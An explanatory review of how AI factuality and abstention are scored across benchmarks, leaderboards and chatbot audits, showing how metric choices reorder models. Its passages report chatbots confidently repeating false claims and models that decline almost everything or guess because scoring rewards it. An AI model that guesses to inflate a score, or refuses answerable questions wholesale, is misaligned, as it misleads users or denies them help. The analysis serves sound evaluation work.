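Sadi and colleagues studied hedges that five open models produced without being asked for their confidence. They used 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one without a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe was this chief?" replaced a question that named Geronimo. Without the detail, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the prompts, and their error rate on the questions they attempted rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

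Across both versions, 64.0% of hedged answers and 40.2% of unhedged ones were wrong, so the hedges carried some information. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the AUROC was only 0.56. The published rates imply that about 128 hedged answers were wrong and 72 were right. Treating every hedged answer as an abstention would avoid those 128 errors but lose the 72 correct answers, which raises the score if the penalty for an error is above roughly 0.56. Even then, about 40% of the remaining answers would be wrong.

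Missing information didn't make the models noticeably more careful in their wording. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers when the question was incomplete and 22.3% when it was complete, a difference that was not statistically significant. They mentioned the missing context or said what they had assumed in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions.

The coding may understate how informative the wording was. Sadi and colleagues put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as a plain statement, so the hedges they counted were mostly phrases such as "I think" and "might". The system prompt also included an instruction to answer concisely, which could have discouraged qualifications. The two raters agreed only moderately on how to classify the wording at first (kappa 0.50), then perfectly after rereading the definitions and rescoring it.

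The raters made a bigger mistake with requests for clarification. They marked many replies such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as incorrect, although the study's rules counted them as abstentions. Both raters gave the same wrong label to all 19 such replies that they both scored, so their high agreement didn't reveal the mistake. A later check changed the labels of 247 replies, 238 of which were responses to incomplete questions. Without that check, almost every request for clarification in the study would have counted as an answer.

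Placing hedges more accurately could make people much less likely to accept wrong statements. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers who knew which of a system's statements were wrong hedged only those, and people's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%. When the system's own uncertainty determined the hedges, 13 of the 42 were on correct statements, and acceptance didn't change significantly.

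## Benchmarks and leaderboards: how the metric changes the ranking

AI companies usually announce a new model with its scores on a few well-known tests, and leaderboards rank models by the same scores. Kalai and colleagues took the ten tests in their survey from four leaderboards that were influential in mid-2025. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, average the results of several existing tests. The other two each cover a single test, SWE-bench (a programming test) and Humanity's Last Exam.

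Nine of the ten tests give no credit for "I don't know", for different reasons. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams without such an option. Omni-MATH and MATH compare the model's final answer with a reference answer. On SWE-bench, faulty code and an admission of uncertainty get the same score. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions, such as writing a summary without commas, so what the model knows hardly matters. WildBench is the exception, though its ten-point scale can still score an honest abstention lower than a reply with invented facts.

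Including IFEval and SWE-bench makes the pattern look slightly worse than it is. Jackson and colleagues note in their announcement of AA-Omniscience that an attempt that might fail can be useful in programming, while nobody benefits from a made-up fact. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails, but a reader has no quick way to check an invented date.

The survey also covers only the most prominent results. HELM contains hundreds of tests, and some accept "I don't know", including the social-bias test BBQ, which appears on a separate safety leaderboard. This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument more than it weakens it, because developers competing for the main average have little reason to care about a test outside it.

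At least one such average has changed since then. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combined ten tests, and AA-Omniscience was not among them. By April 2026, AA-Omniscience was one of the ten, so wrong answers could lower a model's place in a headline ranking, though only through that one test.

### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI program wrote them from authoritative sources, tested them against models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough, and revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Models answer from memory, without web search.

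Another model sorts the answers into four categories. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

| Answer | Category | Points toward the net score |
|---|---|---|
| "24.8" | Correct | 1 |
| "25" | Partially correct | 0 |
| "28.0" | Incorrect | −1 |
| A statement that the model is not certain | Not attempted | 0 |

The rounded answer scores no higher than an abstention, although it would be good enough for many users. It also lowers the hallucination rate slightly, because that rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that are not correct, including partial ones.

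Artificial Analysis publishes the net score, accuracy and hallucination rate side by side, and a different model has led on each of them at four dates over the past year:

| Date | Best net score | Best accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
| 24 April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
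| 5 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| 1 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the test. Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46 and answered 68% of questions correctly, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude gave about nine more correct answers per hundred questions and made about 17 more errors. It would rank ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty for an error were less than roughly half a point.

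Gemini 4 Argon was not among the three models with the best net scores, so its score was at most 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, it must therefore have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It could overtake Gemini 4 Carbon only if the scoring deducted roughly four points or more for each error.

The same calculation explains why GPT-5.5 ranked first on accuracy in April but third on net score. It got 57% of the questions right and 37% wrong, so it gave a false answer to about 86% of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was at most 56% accurate and had a net score of 33, so it was wrong on at most about 23% of the questions.

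An overall ranking can also hide differences between subjects. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, but GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

### How a tiny model came first

MiniCPM5-1B, the September leader on hallucination rate, has about one billion parameters, far fewer than any leading commercial model. It probably reached 1% by declining to answer nearly every question. A model that gets 5 of 100 questions right, gets 1 wrong and abstains on the other 94 has a hallucination rate of 1/95, or about 1%, but its accuracy is 5% and its net score is 4.

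The September leaderboard, as Jackson and colleagues summarised it, gave only the model's hallucination rate, so this explanation is an inference, though a fairly safe one. A rate of 1% means that at most about one answer in a hundred was wrong. The Jais Team's *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of open Arabic-centred models, gives AA-Omniscience results for five models with roughly one to three billion parameters, and none got more than 10% right. If MiniCPM5-1B's accuracy was similar, it must have left about 90% of the questions unanswered or partly answered.

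A model with a low hallucination rate is therefore not necessarily a useful source of facts, though it may still be a useful component of a larger system. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a small model that can detect when it lacks an answer could work well with search tools, since it could look up what it lacks. To test that, an evaluator would have to check whether the model declines the questions it would get wrong and answers the ones it would get right. A model that declines every question provides no evidence that it can tell them apart.

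MiniCPM5-1B is no longer in the top three on the November leaderboard, where the third-lowest rate is 14%. By then, Artificial Analysis had released version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy. It warns that this change lowers most models' scores even though the models haven't become worse.

Removing easy questions affects the three measures differently. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and skips 20, and the new version drops 20 of the questions it got right:

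| Measure | 100 questions | 80 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Net score | 40 | 25 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 50% |

The hallucination rate stays the same because it doesn't count correct answers. The new questions alone are therefore unlikely to have moved MiniCPM5-1B from 1% to more than 14%, and the November leaderboard may not include that model. Either way, accuracy and net scores from before and after the revision are not directly comparable.

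### SimpleQA Verified and the cautious Jais models

The Jais Team promotes its models as cautious. It reports a "non-hallucination rate", the share of a model's non-correct responses that are abstentions. On SimpleQA Verified, the corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the largest Jais 3 model reached 93.5%, compared with less than 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same Jais model also had by far the lowest F-score of the large models.

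The two published measures are enough to recover the number of correct, wrong and unattempted answers:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Non-hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 752 | 248 | 0 | 75.2% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 722 | 276 | 2 | 72.3% | 0.7% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 548 | 439 | 13 | 55.2% | 2.9% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 256 | 272 | 472 | 33.5% | 63.4% | −1.6% |
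| MiniMax-M3 | 215 | 433 | 352 | 26.1% | 44.8% | −21.8% |
| Jais 3 375B | 30 | 63 | 907 | 5.5% | 93.5% | −3.3% |

The Jais Team concludes that its model answers fewer questions but is much less likely to present a wrong answer as a fact. This is true across all the questions asked, since Jais 3 made 63 errors and Gemini 248. But when Jais 3 did answer, it was right only 32% of the time, compared with 75% for Gemini, so a user has more reason to doubt an answer to one of these questions if it comes from Jais 3.

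Jais 3 would overtake Gemini if the penalty for an error were more than about 3.9 points. At that penalty, both would score well below zero, so a program that always said "I don't know" would beat them. The case for Jais 3 is stronger in a system that can search the web whenever the model declines to answer. The Jais Team has this use in mind, but SimpleQA Verified doesn't test it.

The caution also depends on the "thinking" setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it replies. All the figures above come from runs with this set to high or very high. With low-effort thinking, every Jais 3 model had a non-hallucination rate below 3% on this test and a higher F-score. The largest model would drop from the top of one ranking to near the bottom without any change to its parameters.

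The rise in the F-score is expected, because its hidden threshold is half of a system's current score. At an F-score of 5.5%, any guess with more than about a 2.7% chance of being right raises the score. A developer who chose the setting by F-score would therefore make Jais 3 guess.

### One model, two levels of caution

The Jais Team ran AA-Omniscience too, and several models behaved quite differently on it:

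| Model | Non-hallucination rate, SimpleQA Verified | Non-hallucination rate, AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2.8% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 54.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 44.8% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.4% | 45.5% |
| Jais 3 375B | 93.5% | 82.6% |

The prompt is a likely reason for the large increases. AA-Omniscience normally includes an instruction to answer only when confident, while SimpleQA questions usually have none. But the prompt can't explain everything, since Claude Sonnet 5 and Jais 3 became less cautious, and the tests also differ in subject. A hallucination rate from one test is a poor guide to how often a model will guess on another.

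Gemini's abstentions also change the ranking on AA-Omniscience. GPT-5.6 Sol had the higher accuracy, 70.5% against 64.2%. But Gemini declined more than half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, so its net score was higher, at about 48 against 43.

### Questions that have no answer

Every question on SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model that abstains has failed to answer, even if abstaining was more sensible than guessing. Other tests, such as AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025), include questions that a model should decline to answer. Some have a false premise, some lack a necessary detail, and some have no known answer. A model could not answer these correctly by remembering more facts or by making a lucky guess.

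A program that declined everything would get full marks on a test made up only of such questions, so evaluators need to mix in ordinary ones. HalluScore, an Arabic test that the Jais Team also used, mixes the two. Of its 621 questions, 266 have a false or unanswerable premise that the model should reject.

On HalluScore, Gemini 3.8 Flash was 86.0% accurate, GPT-5.6 Sol 82.3% and Jais 3 375B 70.9%. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 355 ordinary questions correctly, it must have rejected at least 156 of the 266 faulty premises to reach its score. Yet it almost never abstained on SimpleQA Verified. Recognizing that a question makes no sense seems to be a partly separate ability from recognizing that one does not know a fact.

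A single accuracy figure for a test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions doesn't show how well a model handled each kind. Jais 3 375B's published total is consistent with it having rejected anywhere from about a third of the faulty premises to all of them. Separate scores for the two kinds of question would show how many it rejected.

### Retrieval products and the penalty of four points

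Do Rosario and colleagues tested three commercial retrieval products on the 1,000 SimpleQA Verified questions. They collected one web document for each question and gave all the products the same documents. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these questions as "canaries" to test whether a product would indicate that the answer was missing from its documents.

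Each product answered every question three times, and three models from different companies graded the answers without being shown which product had produced them. All three models gave the same grade on 98.9% of the answers.

| Product | Accuracy | Abstentions | Selective accuracy | Canary questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% |
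| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% |

The products were about equally reliable when they answered, so the ranking depends mostly on how often they declined and how the researchers scored the canaries. Google's product answered canaries correctly 33 times over the three runs, while OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's each did so six times. All of these correct answers received the full penalty.

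Scoring those answers as correct instead changes some of the rankings. The figures in the last column follow from the published scores and counts:

| Penalty | Published scores | Scores if correct canary answers count as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI 0.925, Google 0.916, CustomGPT.ai 0.840 | Google 0.938, OpenAI 0.929, CustomGPT.ai 0.844 |
| 4 | OpenAI 0.862, Google 0.793, CustomGPT.ai 0.767 | OpenAI 0.872, Google 0.848, CustomGPT.ai 0.777 |
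| 9 | OpenAI 0.757, CustomGPT.ai 0.645, Google 0.588 | OpenAI 0.777, Google 0.698, CustomGPT.ai 0.665 |

At the main penalty of 4, OpenAI's product comes first whether or not a correct canary answer counts as an error. The paper's claim that it leads at every penalty from 1 to 9 holds only if such answers count as errors. CustomGPT.ai's rise to second place at a penalty of 9 also requires that rule.

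There is a reasonable case for the stricter rule. A law firm that searches its own contracts wants to know what they say, and a model's general knowledge can't supply a clause that was not in its training data. Do Rosario and colleagues expect that a product that never declines to answer will invent answers there, but they tested only public facts. On public facts, the rule gives a true statement from memory the same score as a falsehood. It measures whether a product sticks to its documents, not whether it is truthful, and would be clearer as a separate score.

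### Long answers: precision rewards saying less

All these tests use short answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a reply with several vague claims is harder to classify, and they avoid the problem in their theory by treating each response as either valid or an error. Evaluators of long answers usually split the text into claims and check each one.

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) breaks model-written biographies into short factual statements, checks them against Wikipedia and reports precision, the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. SAFE (Jerry Wei et al., 2024) checks claims with web searches instead. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) first sets aside sentences that can't be verified, such as advice and opinions, so that a model doesn't lose points for including them.

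Precision has the same weakness as selective accuracy. A model can reach 100% by stating only three safe facts about a famous person. In a related objection, Do Rosario and colleagues say that FActScore and similar methods don't account for the choice between answering and declining.

F1@K, the measure that accompanied SAFE, counters this by asking for a certain number of supported claims, K. Let S be the number of supported claims and n the number of all claims checked. Precision is S/n. Recall is S/K, with a maximum of 1, so a model that gives only half of the facts wanted gets at most half of the recall. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. As long as S is no larger than K, it simplifies to

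F1@K = 2S/(n + K).

The choice of K can decide which answer is best. Imagine three biographies of the same scientist:

| Biography | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@3 | F1@30 | F1@60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 30 | 27 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Long | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Each biography ranks first at one value of K. The long one ranks first at K = 60 even though 18 of its claims lack support. No value of K is right for every request, since a user may want one sentence or three pages.

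F1@K also brings back an incentive to guess. As with SimpleQA's F-score, adding a claim raises the score on average if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The medium biography scores 0.60 at K = 60, so it would gain from any claim with more than a 30% chance of being supported. The incentive disappears once the biography has K supported claims, because further claims can't raise recall and unsupported ones lower precision.

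### What "not supported" leaves out

These methods usually put every claim that the evidence doesn't support into one category. A biography might say that a scientist was born in 1931, when the records give 1913, and that she kept bees, which no available source mentions. The birth year is false, but the claim about bees may be true. Both lower precision by the same amount, so the score can't distinguish a model that contradicts the record from one that adds claims the record doesn't cover.

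The merger also makes the score depend on which sources are searched. A newspaper may support a claim that Wikipedia doesn't cover, so adding it can change the claim's label even though the biography is the same. This most affects people with little written about them, because more of the true claims about them have no source that a program can find. Separate labels for "contradicted" and "no evidence found", like FEVER's Refuted and NotEnoughInfo, would show which problem a model has.

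Newer tests of long work often score it against a checklist of requirements instead of counting claims. The Jais Team wrote 220 professional tasks in Arabic, each with a median of 30 criteria, and counts a task as solved if the work earns more than 75% of the available points. Saying less doesn't help under this rule, because each missing item loses points. The criteria can also reward openness about evidence. In one task, a journalist's memo on film-festival grants has to separate what an official document states from what the writer calculated.

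However, work containing a false statement can still clear the 75% mark. Only 54 of the 220 tasks include criteria that take points off. In 2026, Artificial Analysis was much stricter in its version of a test from Harvey, a legal AI company. The revised rules in its list of evaluations give a legal document no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion. That makes sense for a court filing, where one invented case can ruin the document, but it would be harsh on a long travel guide with one wrong opening time. Judges also have to decide which errors are material.

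### Reading a leaderboard

A model's name often doesn't fully identify what a leaderboard ranks. Artificial Analysis lists the same model several times with different amounts of reasoning. Some of its Claude entries also list a "fallback", such as Opus 4.8 for Claude Fable 5, which suggests that a second model answers some of the questions and the score may reflect both.

Two evaluators can also get different results from nominally the same test. The Jais Team reports 70.5% accuracy for GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Omniscience, while the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis listed for any model in September 2026 was 67%. The Jais Team probably used the 600 public questions, since all its accuracy figures correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 600. Artificial Analysis reports that net scores on its public and private questions are nearly the same on average, so differences in settings or grading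 may explain part of the gap.

Instructions can differ even within one comparison. Do Rosario and colleagues told the OpenAI and Google products to rely on the documents and gave them a phrase to use when declining to answer. They could not give CustomGPT.ai's product the same instructions, yet it declined most often. The other two products' abstention rates therefore partly reflect the researchers' prompt, not just the products as sold.

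Unlike the open-rubric experiments, neither AA-Omniscience nor the retrieval test gives models the exact penalty. A very cautious model can therefore score lower than an equally knowledgeable one that needs less confidence to answer, although the cautious model might be the better choice in a hospital.

Finally, an abstention count doesn't show why a model declined. AA-Omniscience's "not attempted" category is as broad as SimpleQA's. Do Rosario and colleagues could look into the reasons because they recorded what the products retrieved. CustomGPT.ai's product declined 289 times on questions that the documents did cover, and each of these scores zero. In 258 of those cases it returned no citations, so its search had probably failed and declining was sensible. In the other 31 it had found sources and still declined. Better search would help with most of the 258, while the 31 may call for a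 less cautious model.

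## Audits of public chatbots: how non-answers and missing context are counted

Leaderboards such as Artificial Analysis's mostly test models on fixed sets of exam-style questions. Auditors ask public chatbots everyday questions, such as whether a rumour is true or when voter registration closes, and usually have people grade the replies. News reports tend to reduce each audit to a single percentage, which depends heavily on whether the auditors count a non-response as a failure and on how serious a flaw must be for an answer to fail.

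### Two meanings of "fail rate"

NewsGuard (2025), an American company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots with false claims from the news. It sorts the responses into debunks (which refute the claim), repeats (which present it as fact) and non-responses. In June 2025, it collected 330 responses from 11 chatbots and counted 198 debunks, 94 repeats and 38 non-responses.

NewsGuard's monthly fail rate combines false claims and non-responses. It was 40% for June. *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a fail rate of 25%, from 20% false claims and 5% non-responses. The fail rate is therefore 1 minus accuracy, so a chatbot that replies "I can't confirm that" scores as badly as one that repeats the false claim.

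The company's one-year report used a different headline. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the leading ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025 and leads with the share of responses that repeated false claims. The other measures below follow from the published rates of false claims and non-responses:

| Measure | August 2024 | August 2025 | Direction |
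|---|---|---|---|
| False claims repeated (error rate) | 18% | 35% | Worse |
| Non-responses | 31% | 0% | Depends on the user |
| Debunks (accuracy) | 51% | 65% | Better |
| Monthly fail rate | 49% | 35% | Better |
| Selective accuracy | 74% | 65% | Worse |
| Net score | 33% | 30% | Slightly worse |

The chatbots improved on NewsGuard's monthly measure but got worse on its new headline measure. A NewsGuard (2025) press release added to the confusion by announcing that the "average fail rate doubles". The rate of false claims did roughly double, but the fail rate as the July report defines it fell by 14 points.

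If correcting a false claim earns one point and not answering earns zero, the 2025 chatbots outscore the 2024 ones only when the penalty for repeating the claim is below about 0.8 points. Most people would probably set a higher penalty, because a user who gets no answer can still look elsewhere, while one who gets a confident confirmation may stop looking. With a higher penalty, the headline is fair. But it leaves out the benefit of answering, which is that the chatbots corrected the false claim in 65% of responses in 2025, compared with 51% a year earlier.

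NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which gave chatbots material on recent events and also exposed them to propaganda sites. This is plausible, but each audit uses claims from the current news, so part of the change could come from harder claims. The result also depends on which months are compared. Had NewsGuard compared August 2024 with July 2025, the rate of false claims would have risen only from 18% to 20%, and the fail rate would have almost halved, from 49% to 25%. The July audit covered one more chatbot, but one chatbot out of 11 can't explain the 15-point difference between July and August 2025.

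The results for individual chatbots are even less certain. AdNews' *AI false information rate nearly doubles* (2025) lists false-claim rates of 56.67% for Inflection's Pi, 46.67% for Perplexity, 16.67% for Gemini and 10% for Claude. These percentages fit 30 responses per chatbot, so Claude repeated three false claims and Gemini five. Their 95% confidence intervals, roughly 2–27% for Claude and 6–35% for Gemini, overlap widely. Perplexity's increase is harder to explain by chance, because it had repeated no false claims in August 2024, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025).

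All the test claims are false, so a chatbot that rejected every rumour would get a perfect score. The audit needs some surprising but true claims to detect this.

### Why chatbots used to decline more often

The non-responses of 2024 included both abstentions and refusals: NewsGuard mentions chatbots that cited the end date of their training data and others that wouldn't discuss sensitive topics. Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen (2024), in *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-checks*, put 100 questions about the British general election to three chatbots. ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity generally answered, while Gemini often declined. Counting non-responses as failures would penalise Gemini heavily in such a test, but counting only false statements would favour it.

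The same problem affects comparisons between languages. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reports fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese for ten leading chatbots. These rates include non-responses, so the share of false answers may be below 50%. The paper also reports that the chatbots made more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English, so non-responses alone don't explain the gap.

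Most chatbots now answer nearly every question. They declined 0.5% of the questions in a news audit and 0.8% in a health audit, both with data from 2025. How non-responses are coded therefore has little effect on the results of either audit, but a large effect on comparisons with 2024.

### Comparing chatbots with search engines

A user who avoids chatbots because of a 35% rate will probably search the web instead, and that can also turn up falsehoods. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines with queries about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were better than search engines at not spreading them uncritically. AI summaries above the search results did worse.

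This comparison is more useful than a chatbot's error rate alone, but search results are harder to grade because one page can list a fact-check, a propaganda site and an irrelevant article. An auditor could grade only the first link, judge the page as a whole, or count a failure if any link repeats the claim. The last rule would be very strict. If each of ten links had an independent 10% chance of repeating the claim, about 65% of pages would fail, even though 90% of links would not repeat it.

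It is also easier for a chatbot to avoid spreading a falsehood uncritically than to debunk it. A chatbot that gives no answer does only the first, so a system's ranking could depend on which of the two the auditors count.

### From 81% to 14% in one study

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) presents a much larger audit, led by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", came from real searches.

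Journalists graded 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing (adding a judgement that the cited source doesn't contain). For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". For accuracy, a significant issue was one that could materially mislead the reader.

The press release from EBU (2025) led its findings with the 45% of answers that had at least one significant issue. Several other headlines were available from the same grades:

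| What counts as a failure | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Any issue on any criterion | 81% |
| A significant issue on any criterion | 45% |
| A significant sourcing issue | 31% |
| A significant inaccuracy, including in quotations | 20% |
| A significant lack of context | 14% |

Because one significant issue is enough to fail a response, adding a criterion can't lower the total and may raise it. The 45% therefore measures how often answers fell short of public broadcasters' editorial standards, and it overstates the share of false answers by a factor of two or more.

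The auditors left refusals out of these figures. Chatbots refused only 17 of the study's 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions added by some broadcasters, so counting all 17 as failures would raise the 45% by less than half a point.

The cut-off also changes the ranking of the assistants. The last two columns come from the counts in the study's appendix and cover general factual accuracy, without the separate question about quotations:

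| Assistant | Significant issue of any kind | Significant inaccuracy | Any inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 13.9% | 50.1% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18.4% | 45.3% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 19.9% | 51.5% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 16.3% | 45.7% |

Gemini was by far the worst overall because 72% of its responses had significant sourcing problems. Yet it had the lowest rate of significant inaccuracies, or the third-lowest if minor ones are included. It also had significant problems with quotations in 59 of the 290 responses that contained them. Its missing sources may have hidden some errors, since the journalists found it harder to check facts when they couldn't trace the evidence.

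The 81% figure is less reliable than the 45% figure. Project teams at each broadcaster rechecked every "significant" rating, but the methodology describes no similar check for "some issues". A strict journalist could easily flag a small flaw that a more lenient one would ignore, and this can change whether a response counts toward the 81%.

### Half of health answers, or a fifth

In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues (*Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, 2026) asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated 30% of the 250 responses "somewhat problematic" and 19.6% "highly problematic", according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026).

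BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, combined the two grades in the title of its press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026). "One in five health answers highly problematic" would have been just as accurate. Most of the 124 problematic responses were in the milder category, which had 75, compared with 49 in the more serious one.

"Problematic" also covers more than false answers. Rediff's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Provide Inaccurate Health Advice* (2026) gives the definition as a response that could plausibly steer a lay user towards ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance. An answer could meet that definition by giving a proven therapy and an unproven one equal space, even if each sentence were true. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* nevertheless describes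 half of the answers as "inaccurate and incomplete".

In their abstract, Tiller and colleagues report only two refusals, both from Meta AI. Reclassifying them could change the total of 49.6% by at most 0.8 points. The choice of subjects matters more, because the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. An audit with more vaccine questions would probably have had a lower total.

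### Voting questions: between 5% and 90%

Headline figures vary most among audits of chatbot answers about American elections in 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes research by Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm, for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). In October, 5.1% of answers from seven AI products contained a clear factual error. Including misleading claims raised the figure to 10.9%.

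For questions about how and when to vote, IFPG reported that 13.9% of answers were inaccurate or out of date, and that errors in 5.9% could cause a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The 13.9% figure is a better measure of accuracy, but the 5.9% figure is closer to the harm that worries election officials.

Forum AI, a startup that evaluates models, published much higher figures. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that 90% of election answers from four chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Only about 36% contained a factual error, so more than half of the answers failed without one. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* describes a later test of eight chatbots, in which the error rate was nearly 40%.

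Even the two counts of factual errors, 5.1% and nearly 40%, differ more than sevenfold. The audits used different questions and chatbots, and IFPG counted only clear errors, while Forum AI counted any answer with at least one error. Forum AI would therefore count a long answer with 20 correct statements and one wrong date, but a grader using IFPG's rule might not.

Forum AI also used AI models as graders. Its *Introducing NewsBench* reports that these graders reached 86% agreement with a consensus of experts, and that about 30% of all responses contained an error. If the 86% applied directly to whether an answer contains an error, the experts' own figure could be anywhere from 16% to 44%, depending on whether the graders' mistakes were mostly false alarms or missed errors. Readers can't tell which from the agreement figure alone, so the auditors would need to publish how often each kind of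 mistake occurred.

### A rule for one nation presented as a rule for four

A true/false grade can miss answers that mislead by omission. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reports an example in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first results from its benchmark, published in October 2026. When asked about rules that differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

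Suppose someone asks whether voters need ID and a chatbot replies, "Yes, you must show photo ID at the polling station." That is right for a council election in England but wrong for one in Scotland. If the reference answer is "yes", the reply counts as correct. If the reference answer lists each nation's rules, a grader using SimpleQA's categories could mark the reply "incorrect" because it contradicts the Scottish rule, or "not attempted" because it seems incomplete. "Not attempted" would be an odd grade for a reply that expresses no doubt.

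Full Fact's staff asked the models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored each answer separately on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Full Fact describes the overall picture as "mixed". The models answered many questions reliably and never repeated the central falsehood behind some of the most sensitive ones, but they sometimes presented old information as current. These findings are harder to quote than a percentage, but they tell developers more about what to fix.

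TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the models as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and describes several of their errors. Gemini once answered 12,210 when asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a running total of 14,526 that also included 1 August, so its answer included an extra day. An exact-match grader would mark this as wrong as an invented number, but a grader who allowed a small margin might accept it.

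Repeating the questions revealed errors that a one-day audit could miss. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models correctly answered 2025 on some days and wrongly answered 2022 on others. The scoring rule also affects how such inconsistency is counted. A model with a 95% chance of being right each day would be about 95% accurate over ten weeks, but if one wrong answer were enough to fail the question, it would have a 97% chance of failing.

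### How much context is enough?

EBU's graders assessed context as a separate criterion, judging whether a non-expert would get enough information and relevant perspectives to understand the answer. In one response, ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024 (11%). Every number in the answer came from the source, but the answer was misleading because the source had examined only 29 of the 219 events in detail and found an effect in 25 of those (86%).

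Omissions were common, but the journalists rated most of them as minor. They found significant problems with context in 14% of responses and "some issues" in another 31%. The total of 45% is, by coincidence, the same as the study's headline figure. Either 14% or 45% could be quoted accurately, depending on whether the lesser issues are counted, so an AI company could choose the lower figure and a campaign against misleading AI the higher one.

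Copilot had the highest rate of significant context problems, at 23% of responses, compared with about 10% for ChatGPT and Perplexity. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot's answers were the shortest. Copilot also had the smallest share of answers with any factual inaccuracy, a fraction of a percentage point below Perplexity's. Grading accuracy alone would therefore tend to favour short answers, as precision scores do.

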